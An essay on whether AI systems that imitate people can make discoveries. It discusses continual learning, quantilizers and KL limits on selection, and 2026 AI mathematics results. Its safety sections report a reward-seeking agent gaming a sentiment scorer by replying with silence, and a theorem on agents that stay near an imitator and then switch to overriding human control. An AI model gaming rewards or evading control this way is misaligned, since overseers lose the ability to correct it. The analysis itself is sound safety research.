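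Models trained on historical text will be hard to make much stronger, because the surviving text is limited and the scans are poor. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones, though simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

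These collections also contain little science. Royal Society scientific papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, while digitised books from Harvard's libraries make up almost 98%. Both projects used mainly English text, although Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German. A fair version of the 1911 test would need a model trained on a far better record of physics than either of these had.

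Leakage causes the opposite problem, since it could let a model pass undeservedly. Talkie can name the US president of 1936, and it knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A modern footnote or a misdated document is enough to introduce such facts. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their texts, but they admit that removing every trace is hard. In the 1911 test, one recent preface to an old physics book might reveal the answer.

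### What would the 1911 test measure?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind calls language models structurally incapable of the "jump" to a new explanation. He distinguishes this step, abduction, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which finds rules in many observations. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly do the deductions of general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, but he doesn't think it could come up with them, because there was too little data in Einstein's time to find them by induction. He proposes giving AI a simulated physical world to reason about.

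This is too strong as an argument against imitators. An imitator learns from people's guesses as well as their observations, so if people in the record propose explanations, it will propose some too, though they may be bad. Zahavy's case is more convincing where the guess depended on something that was never written down, which is the problem of hidden steps again. For example, Einstein imagined what a falling person would feel, and an imitator with no experience of falling has only his description of it.

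The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects in 1907, and mathematicians had already worked out the necessary geometry by then, so a complete record up to 1911 would contain both. But Einstein only began learning the geometry in 1912, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, and he took about three more years to complete the theory. To follow his path from the same starting point, an imitator has to reproduce that learning.

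### Copying someone who is learning

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that no practical imitator can discover anything new. His argument concerns continual learning, meaning lasting gains in knowledge and skill made while working, after initial training has ended. He has in mind gains as large as those of a 15-year-old who spends the next 20 years becoming a leading expert. Besides remembering more facts, the learner has to acquire concepts, use them to acquire further ones, and sometimes work out things that nobody around her knows.

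Byrnes illustrates the problem with a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. It chooses moves using its weights (another word for its parameters), and it keeps adjusting them as it finds out which moves lead to a higher score:

new weights = old weights + a correction based on recent experience.

An imitator watches this program play *Breakout* as the program improves from random play over a million rounds of learning. The imitator's developers then freeze its weights, as developers usually do after training a language model. The imitator may play well at any level it has seen. But the original program would keep adjusting its weights if it kept playing, and might find strategies it had never shown before. Byrnes predicts that the imitator won't find them.

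His reason is that the frozen imitator has to reproduce, in its ordinary processing, the effect of changes to another system's weights. Language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to choose each token. Even if each layer could carry out one of the learner's corrections, a model with 100 layers could carry out only 100 in one pass, while the learner made a million, each depending on the one before.

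An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power wouldn't have this difficulty. It would consider every possible program, find the one that describes the learner and run it. A transformer can only learn the closest approximation of the learner that its layers can compute. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to run the learning process itself, updating the weights at each step. A developer who does that is relying on the learning process rather than on imitation.

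An imitator can still copy people at different stages of learning. A model could imitate the biochemist as she was on Monday, when she ruined one sample in three, and as she was on Friday, if the record includes people at both levels. Byrnes also accepts that a model may be able to mimic a little learning, such as what a person learns in a minute, but he denies that it can mimic years of learning in a field that the record doesn't contain. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can never lead to superintelligence.

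### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text that it can take into account at one time. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer difficult questions that the books don't answer, and develop the subject further.

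Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not. A typical sentence in a linear algebra textbook explains one unfamiliar concept using another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has to work through all of this in a single pass before it writes its first word. When it writes the second word, its weights haven't changed, so the books are as unfamiliar as before.

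A person given the same books would also understand almost nothing on the first day. After some weeks she would read them easily, because her brain had changed. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, because she would still have to spend the weeks learning. He thinks the model would do no better with the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject.

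The obvious reply is that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass, because it can write down an intermediate conclusion and read it on the next. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens runs a million layers in sequence. It could explain matrices to itself in simple terms, then use that explanation to work out how to multiply them, and so on. Byrnes answers that such notes just make the textbook longer, and each new pass has to make sense of it from the start. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors to an untrained model within one pass.

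His critics point out that the model also stores the results of its processing. When it reads a good explanation of a matrix, it keeps a numerical representation of what it has read, which later passes can reuse without recomputing it. This store changes as the model reads, so it might serve the same purpose as changing weights. However, a representation formed in one layer is available only to higher layers on later passes. Results from the highest layers can return to the lowest only as written tokens, which leave out much of the detail. The critics accept this limit but think a model might succeed despite it.

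Both sides agree about how transformers work but disagree about whether a good enough explanation exists and whether a model could learn to write it. Byrnes concedes that a model could in theory carry out any calculation by writing out its steps, since it could imitate a simple computer without understanding it, but he doesn't think anything like this would produce useful understanding. Talkie's attempts at Python give him some support, since even the successful ones stayed close to the examples. But talkie is a weak model, it saw only a few short examples and no textbook, and models of its kind were improving with size.

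Reward training might teach a model to write better notes. During long tasks, a model would earn more reward if it noticed that it hadn't understood something, tried several explanations and kept the one that worked best. Supporters admit that this could be slow and messy, but they say the same of how people developed linear algebra. Byrnes thinks his objection covers reward training too, because the finished model still has frozen weights. Even if he is wrong, success would help pure imitators only if they could then copy the notes.

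### Retraining on the work so far

Cole Wyeth, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Byrnes that learning within the context window is not enough. He has argued for this view himself, but says it has made his predictions about AI worse overall. He now weakly expects that a modest addition would be enough, such as occasionally pausing to train a model on its own reasoning.

In one version, called context distillation, a model works on a subject with its notes in front of it. Developers then train a new copy to give the same answers without the notes, by reducing

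KL(old model with notes ‖ new model without notes).

The notes no longer take up space in the context window, and the new model can start from what it learned from them. This is still a kind of imitation, but the new model is imitating an earlier model rather than a person. Mistakes in the notes would also pass into the new model's weights. These could include the kind Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own statements as evidence. After many rounds, the model might no longer resemble the people it first learned from.

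Byrnes counts this as continual learning, since the weights do change. He doubts it would work for long without outside help, because he doesn't think a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train themselves to use them. When a critic cited a system that had made progress in mathematics this way, Byrnes replied that it had relied on a program to check its proofs, which human mathematicians did without for most of history. He didn't try to settle the dispute further, saying that time would tell.

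Wyeth also disputes the claim that imitation can't teach a system how to learn. Developers could start with a system that changes its weights as it works, and use records of people to adjust how it makes those changes. The system would then really learn, by imitating how humans learn. Byrnes accepted this in principle, provided that the system can be adjusted to learn as humans do. He then asked why developers wouldn't simply run a million copies of one person at 100 times human speed. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long, and that a safe way to improve on human abilities other than speed would be worth having.

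Byrnes's argument is strongest against a frozen model that learns only from the text in its context. Every serious way around his argument changes the model's weights or adds reward. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, reviews the available methods, including written notes, retrieved documents, compressed stores of context and distillation. Each helps, but the essay leaves open whether together they solve the problem. A model can't hold unlimited notes, and developers can't retrain it on everything it does.

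Forgetting has become a smaller obstacle. Networks used to lose old skills when they trained on new ones, but large models that have already learned from a lot of data lose much less. According to the essay, today's models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each new concept makes the next one easier to learn. The linear algebra experiment requires this kind of learning.

According to the same essay, AI may not need continual learning to reach new insights. Byrnes himself distinguishes learning new concepts from combining familiar ones in new ways, which a frozen model can do. Many discoveries are such combinations, so a pure imitator might find a proof that uses known methods, or connect two papers from different fields, but be unable to build a new field over decades. The new mathematical results of 2026 don't show where the boundary lies, because the AI systems behind them had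 reward training.

### Which of these claims could an experiment settle?

The dispute about copying a learner is the easiest to test. Researchers have trained transformers on the full learning histories of game-playing programs and reported that the transformers then learned too. Byrnes objects that the transformers may only have copied the strategies that the programs eventually found. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent may then need only two, having learned how to beat that opponent without learning how to learn.

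He suggests ending the recordings well before the program reaches its best play. If the imitator keeps improving past the best play in its recordings, it has copied some of the learning, but if it stops near the level where the recordings end, it probably hasn't. The experiment needs only one game, though we would learn less from it about people, whose learning is far more complicated than a deep Q-network's.

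In a very small experiment, one reader of Byrnes's argument trained a network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines. The training recordings were 50 rounds long, but the imitator went on learning correctly until round 100. This shows that a network with frozen weights can in principle copy a learning rule. However, this rule only has to track how often it has tried each machine and how much each has paid. The network also carried a memory forward from step to step, which transformers don't do in the same way.

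The linear algebra experiment would be much more expensive, because developers would have to train a large model from scratch on data with every trace of the subject removed. They could then compare three copies of the model. The first would get only the textbooks, the second could also write unlimited notes, and developers would train the third on the textbooks. If the second did as well as the third on problems from outside the books, Byrnes would be wrong about this case. If it did worse, his critics could still say that a larger model would succeed, so the experiment would have to include several model sizes.

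General relativity is a worse test of Byrnes's argument than linear algebra. If a pure imitator derived the theory from a clean record, that would show imitation can achieve a great deal, but a failure could be due to poor scans, missing German papers or a lack of computing power. Researchers could learn more by giving the model Einstein's assumptions in one run and withholding them in another. If it succeeded only when given the assumptions, that would fit Zahavy's view that models can deduce results from assumptions but can't come up with the assumptions themselves.

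*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* considers rediscovery weak evidence of creativity, since the answer may have reached the system through its training data or the design of the test. A strict cutoff date helps, but the review recommends testing on unsolved problems instead. Before anyone knows the result, researchers should record the question, the information available, the system's set-up and what people contributed. They should then check the result by experiment, observation or formal proof.

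A base model with frozen weights could take that test today on open problems in mathematics, without reward training. Leaked answers would not be a concern because the problems are unsolved. The researchers would also have to report how many attempts the model made, because if a proof checker rejects 999,999 answers and accepts one, the imitator proposed the proof but finding it depended heavily on the checker.

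## How much selection does a discovery need, and what does it cost in safety?

Having an imitator propose a million proofs and a checker pick one is a compromise between copying people and pursuing a goal. Each proof is one a person might have written, however rarely. But the choice among them isn't human, and the more selective the checker is, the less the result resembles what people usually do.

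### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed limiting the selection with a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of actions drawn from a base distribution. Here the base distribution is the imitator's probabilities before selection. Suppose an imitator proposes experiments for the biochemist and q is 0.1. The quantilizer ranks the proposals by expected score and picks from the top 10%, favouring those that the imitator was more likely to propose. It just imitates when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always taking the best-scoring action that the imitator might propose.

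A score rarely covers everything its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make as much money as it can on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash. Quantilizing limits this kind of harm even if nobody anticipated it.

To see how, let p(a) be the imitator's probability for action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer throws away all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up the rest to add up to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

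Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a).

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the last sum is the imitator's. If one proposal in 1,000 would start a fire, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 starts a fire at most 1% of the time. The rate reaches 1% only if every proposal that would start a fire is in the top 10%.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same protection gets a higher average score. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. Each action's probability is therefore capped, and a quantilizer gets the highest average score under these caps by raising the best actions to their caps first.

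An agent with limited ambitions might still build another agent without limits, since that can be an effective way to get things done. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer won't do this if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. That depends on who the demonstrators are, because building a reward-seeking AI is normal work for AI researchers and therefore for a system that imitates them.

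### One proposal in a million

Suppose one in a million of the imitator's proposals would lead to a breakthrough and one in a billion would cause a disaster. Suppose also that the score reliably ranks breakthroughs above ordinary proposals, but may rank disasters at the top as well.

| q | Chance of picking a breakthrough | Upper bound on the chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
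| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.000001 | at least 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

Mild selection is very safe but almost useless for finding the breakthrough. Finding it reliably requires a q of around 10^-6, and the guarantee then allows a disaster in one choice in a thousand.

The risk per breakthrough is about the same in every row, though. A laboratory that carried out a million unselected proposals would expect one breakthrough and run the same one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster. Selection reduces the number of experiments from a million to one. Once q is below the frequency of breakthroughs, further selection can only raise the bound on the chance of a disaster. For a developer who wants a thousand breakthroughs, the bound on the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

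The true risk may be far lower than this bound. If a proposal's score is unrelated to how dangerous it is, the risk stays at one in a billion. The risk approaches the bound when whatever makes a proposal score well also makes it dangerous, for example when a proposal tampers with the scoring.

The one-in-a-billion figure is more worrying because it has to hold for the imitator as well as the person it copies. Selecting one proposal in a million can make the imitator's errors up to a million times more likely. If the imitator gives a probability of one in ten million to a disastrous proposal that no person would make, selection could raise that probability to as much as 10%. Developers would need tens of millions of samples to have a good chance of seeing this error even once.

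Errors in the score matter too. If ten worthless proposals get full marks for every real breakthrough that does, even very hard selection finds a breakthrough only one time in eleven. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of harder selection depends critically on how often the gap between the score and the true goal is extreme. When extreme gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and selecting harder can make the real outcome worse. A proof checker makes almost no such errors, so mathematics can tolerate much harder selection than biology.

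### Ten choices in a row

The bound covers one choice, but a research project involves many. If an agent makes ten successive choices with a q of 0.1, each choice can multiply the probability of an action by 10, so a particular sequence can become 10^10 times as likely.

Suppose a researcher orders chemicals on ten occasions, and on each occasion she has a 10% chance of placing a particular order. Together, those ten orders would produce a poisonous gas. The chance that she places all ten is one in ten billion. But if each happens to be the best-scoring option on its occasion, the quantilizer places all ten with certainty, even though no single order would look unusual.

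This only happens when the harm depends on how the choices combine. If each choice does separate damage and doesn't affect the others, the total expected damage from ten choices at a q of 0.1 is at most ten times what it would be if the researcher made them. But a plan's harm can depend on how its steps combine, and the plans people most fear from AI have many steps.

The problem gets worse with longer projects. In a project with 300 decisions, an agent that discards only the worst-scoring 10% of options each time can make a sequence of decisions 5 × 10^13 times as likely as it would be without discarding. To keep that factor below 1,000, the agent can discard only about the worst 2.3% at each step.

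A designer could instead apply q once, to whole plans. With a q of 0.1, any set of ten orders chosen together would then be at most ten times as likely as before. But the quantilizer would need complete plans to choose from, including what to do after each possible result, and would have to predict how well each one will turn out. For a year of research, that may be nearly as hard as doing the research.

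### When imitating or optimising works better

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that surprises are bad. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) asked what happens without that assumption. He split an action's true value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. The demonstrators may do hidden damage, but no more than k on average.

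If the hidden part can be very bad but never good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, which is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. For example, if k is 1 and the imitator's proposals score 10 on average, imitation guarantees 10 − 1 = 9. If the top 10% of proposals score 30 on average, a q of 0.1 guarantees 30 − 10 = 20. If the top 1% score 50, a q of 0.01 guarantees only 50 − 100 = −50. So in this example, moderate selection gives the best guarantee, and selecting too hard gives a worse one than not selecting.

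If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits don't, quantilizing never gives the best guarantee. Plain optimisation guarantees the highest possible score minus the worst possible harm, and plain imitation guarantees the average score minus k. The designer should use whichever method has the higher guarantee.

If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. Some of the demonstrators' actions may do great hidden harm that their other actions offset. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the ones that offset them. Unlimited harms and benefits seem the most realistic assumption for open-ended research, where a modest-looking experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon and the score may not reflect either.

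Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, but its score rewarded being far to the right. In another, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, but its score rewarded leaning forwards. The third was video pinball, where a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The reward-trained agents exploited all three flaws, in the robot's case by falling over.

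The quantilizers, which learned by imitating only the best-scoring human games, beat the reward-trained agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitators, the quantilizer with a q of 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The theory assumes an exact quantilizer, but these were approximations trained on between 380 and 3,835 recorded games.

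This training method also needs recordings that fall in the top fraction, so it can't work for a breakthrough that nobody has made. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Taking the best of many samples

Developers can approximate a quantilizer without training one by drawing n samples from the imitator and using the best. An output can be chosen only if it is among the samples, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. With 1,000 samples, a disaster that the imitator would cause once in a billion tries has at most a one-in-a-million chance.

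To find the KL divergence from the imitator, give each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the imitator's outputs that score no better. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, whereas the best of n has rank u with density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

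because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. For 1,000 samples this comes to about 5.9 nats, and for a million to about 12.8. A million samples have a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-million breakthrough.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence rather than the exact value. If the imitator has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula is nearly exact when samples rarely repeat, as with long texts. They also report that the best of 1,000 samples beats a single sample at most 99.9% of the time, and that in experiments this method often balanced reward and divergence better than reinforcement learning did.

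A small divergence is much less reassuring when it doesn't come from sampling. Suppose an engineer lets an agent choose any policy that stays within 5.9 nats of the imitator. The largest probability s that the agent can give to the one-in-a-billion disaster satisfies

s × ln(s/10^-9) + (1 − s) × ln[(1 − s)/(1 − 10^-9)] = 5.9,

which makes s about 31%. The best of 1,000 samples has the same divergence but can't make the disaster more likely than one in a million. The difference arises because KL divergence is an average, so the agent can spend its whole allowance on one kind of action, while sampling caps every action separately.

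The KL penalty used to train language models has the same weakness. The policy that best balances reward r against a penalty of strength β multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales. If an answer's reward is 20β higher than the others', it can become up to 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes an intermediate method that draws n samples and chooses among them at random, favouring higher rewards. It approaches the penalized policy as n grows, but for any fixed n it can make an answer at most n times as likely.

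### What Go shows about selection

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professionals. AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves put the chance of a person playing there at one in 10,000. The program played it anyway because its other calculations, which drew on games against itself, showed that the move was good.

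If a human-trained network gives a move a one-in-10,000 chance in some position, an agent that always plays it there departs from the network by about 9.2 nats at that step. A quantilizer would need a q of around 10^-4 to play the move reliably. With a q of 0.1, it would play the move at most once in 1,000 tries. AlphaGo, however, used the network's predictions to choose which moves to examine first and looked ahead to see where they led, rather than sampling blindly.

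The human-like suggestions were useful to select from. An earlier version of AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained network than when it used a network that had improved by self-play, even though the second network was the stronger player. This is probably because people try a wider variety of good moves.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It predicted professional moves less accurately than a similar network trained on human games, but within a day it was beating the program that used that network. It later beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to none. Google DeepMind (2017) attributed its strength to no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

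This is good evidence that imitation limits how well a program can play Go, but Go is a special case. The score measures exactly what the designers want, the program can play millions of games quickly, and no move can hurt anyone. Selection therefore did not reduce safety. A research agent usually has slow experiments and a score that only roughly measures what its designers want, and some of its options are dangerous, so the designers have much more reason to keep its decisions close to what people would do.

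### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

A 2025 conference paper by Cohen and colleagues examines a reward-seeking agent that must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a model that imitates a person. If the agent were compared with the person herself, any action she would never take would carry an infinite penalty. But the imitator only approximates her, so the agent can stay close to the imitator without being close to her.

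For example, suppose a person never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the reward-seeker each take it 0.5% of the time. The reward-seeker's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's is only 0.005 nats, but the reward-seeker's divergence from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues expect this gap to open up in new situations, where it is uncertain what a person would do, so a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions she would never take. A reward-seeker can look for the highest-reward actions among these and make them much more likely. Maximising reward is also simple to describe, so a predictor that favours simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule it out.

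Their theorem makes this precise for an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more initial weight. For any program that describes the person, there is a slightly longer one that matches it until some event first happens, such as the start of 2040, and then gets as much reward as it can. The two programs make identical predictions until then, so data from before the event cannot favour one over the other.

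Suppose the second program needs 1,000 extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for the best actions. The predictor then still assigns at least 2^-1000 of its total belief to such programs. Switching to the behaviour they predict makes the agent diverge from the predictor by at most minus the logarithm of that share, which is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats. This limit doesn't grow with the number of actions, so over ten million actions it averages about 0.00007 nats per action.

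The agent can also copy the imitator exactly until the event, which uses none of its allowance and leaves all of it for the switch. More training data helps very little, because it only rules out events that have already happened. The simplest event still to come gets harder to describe as time passes, but this difficulty grows more slowly than any steadily growing quantity a computer could calculate.

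This ends badly if an agent can permanently secure the most reward only by overriding human control, and is clever enough to realize it. Cohen and colleagues assume both. Their theorem also concerns a predictor that nobody can build, but they treat it as a warning about real predictors as they become more careful and open-minded.

Total variation distance would be a worse measure than KL divergence because it depends on how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the action was before. An agent allowed to move a small amount of probability could move all of it to the action with the highest reward, even if a perfect imitator would never take that action.

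### Teaching a model to say nothing

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

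With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies take up very little space, so the agent could collect many half-points before the conversation ended. It switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The agent used most of the nats at the start, because once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time.

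An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that fraction of real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from how people behave.

Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the conversations. It chose the original Mixtral's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%. It also rated Mixtral's teaching more complex and less predictable than the 20-nat agent's in 96% of comparisons.

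When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversations' length without raising the allowance, the divergence per token halved, but silent turns stayed about as common for the 10-nat agents and became more common for the 20-nat agents. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour.

The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a reward-seeker can find, with little KL divergence, a simple, unhuman habit that an imitator hadn't ruled out. It doesn't show that the best strategies for getting reward are generally simple, since silence was simple for other reasons. The experiment was also small, and its results cover only six of the seven trained agents because one of the 10-nat agents had learned too little. Mixtral is far weaker than today's models, and silence is a harmless failure.

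### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The reward-seeker would have to stay close to a different imitator, their earlier cautious design, which asks for help when its models of the person disagree. If one of those models is the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. The reward-seeker's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second.

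This would close the gap that the theorem relies on, because an action the person would never take gets a probability of exactly zero. KL limits would still be weak for actions that she takes very rarely. With an allowance of 5.9 nats, the agent could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion human action to about 31%. To prevent that, a developer would have to add a cap on each action, as a quantilizer does.

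Like the cautious imitator, the proposal also needs an impractical amount of computation. A group of separately trained models would need less, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. If the models disagree too much, there may be no policy that fits within the allowance, and the agent then has to stop or ask for help.

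The caution also makes discovery harder. Suppose two plausible models give an unusual experiment a probability of one in a million and a third gives it one in a trillion. The cautious imitator uses the lowest figure, so choosing that experiment with certainty takes 27.6 nats instead of 13.8. Models of a person are most likely to disagree about ideas unlike any she has had before, and those are the ideas a research agent would most need to be free to choose. Cohen and colleagues expect the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but they don't show how to reach the best possible performance.

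## Do the AI systems that now do research still act like people?

The leading AI companies train their research systems on rewards rather than building them as cautious imitators, and in 2026 those systems solved problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. The proofs are only partial evidence about whether the systems act like people. A proof can look human even if the search behind it didn't, and a system that proves theorems much as a mathematician would might still behave very differently when someone is grading it.

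### Two results from October 2026

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

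An OpenAI model refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm takes about

2^(C × n × log log n/√(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c. It shrinks very slowly, though. Leaving out C, it is still about two thirds when n is 2^100. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version will ever beat the standard practical method.

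Anthropic published its own refutation the same week. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. A person writing 1,000 words a day would need nearly 30 years to write that much. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Two companies' models reached the result independently, so it probably wasn't a fluke.

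It is harder to say how new the ideas were. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including some on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few experts on 3-SAT would have reason to study. This looks like something a well-read imitator might do by pooling knowledge across fields, although a citation doesn't show how much the algorithm depends on the cited work. Two computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. So people could understand the result, even if not the first version. Impagliazzo called OpenAI's original write-up completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report from *China Science Daily*, and outside experts helped produce a clearer one before publication.

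OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results released on 6 October, seemed stranger. The conjecture concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where the arithmetic wraps around as on a clock. It holds that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT and thousands of related problems. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which are ways of writing information so redundantly that a few spot checks reveal errors.

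Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. When she first saw the code used in the proof, she called it "some alien craziness", according to her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She then spent weeks studying it with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and with help from GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she was calling the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code that people already used (Aaronson 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*). In a November talk, she explained where attempts with two older codes had got stuck and how the new one avoids their limits (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). The proof therefore continues an approach that people had developed, but experts who knew that approach well had never seen the code at its centre.

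Some of the strangeness was bad writing. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on an early manuscript by Johan Håstad. He checked every step but couldn't explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. A reader can't easily tell a nonhuman idea from a badly explained human one.

A proof can now be checked before people understand it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

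### Old methods and new ones

Other results range from extending known methods to using apparently new ones. An OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns covering a network with loops so that each link lies in exactly two. Scientific American reported that the model combined methods people had already tried and got a little further with them. Another OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It also used existing mathematical tools, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that they had apparently not been used on this problem before. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes a ChatGPT proof that used a method no human had thought of.

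Henry Yuen's experience lies in between. In 2016 he proved that players who repeat a certain kind of quantum game many times in parallel become less likely to win every round, but he couldn't show that their chances fall exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and uses further techniques to overcome the limits of his strategy. A month earlier he had given the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

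People dispute who supplied the ideas for one famous result. OpenAI announced in September that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Until the dispute is resolved, the proof is poor evidence about what an AI can think of by itself.

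The published results are also a selection. Aaronson understands that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, using an average of three hours of heavy computing for each one it solved. Whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field, wasn't among the solved problems. Fortnow believes that it needs new techniques which AI won't find unaided, but he admits that in 2022 he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all. One new code doesn't refute Byrnes either, because his doubt was about building new concepts on earlier ones for years.

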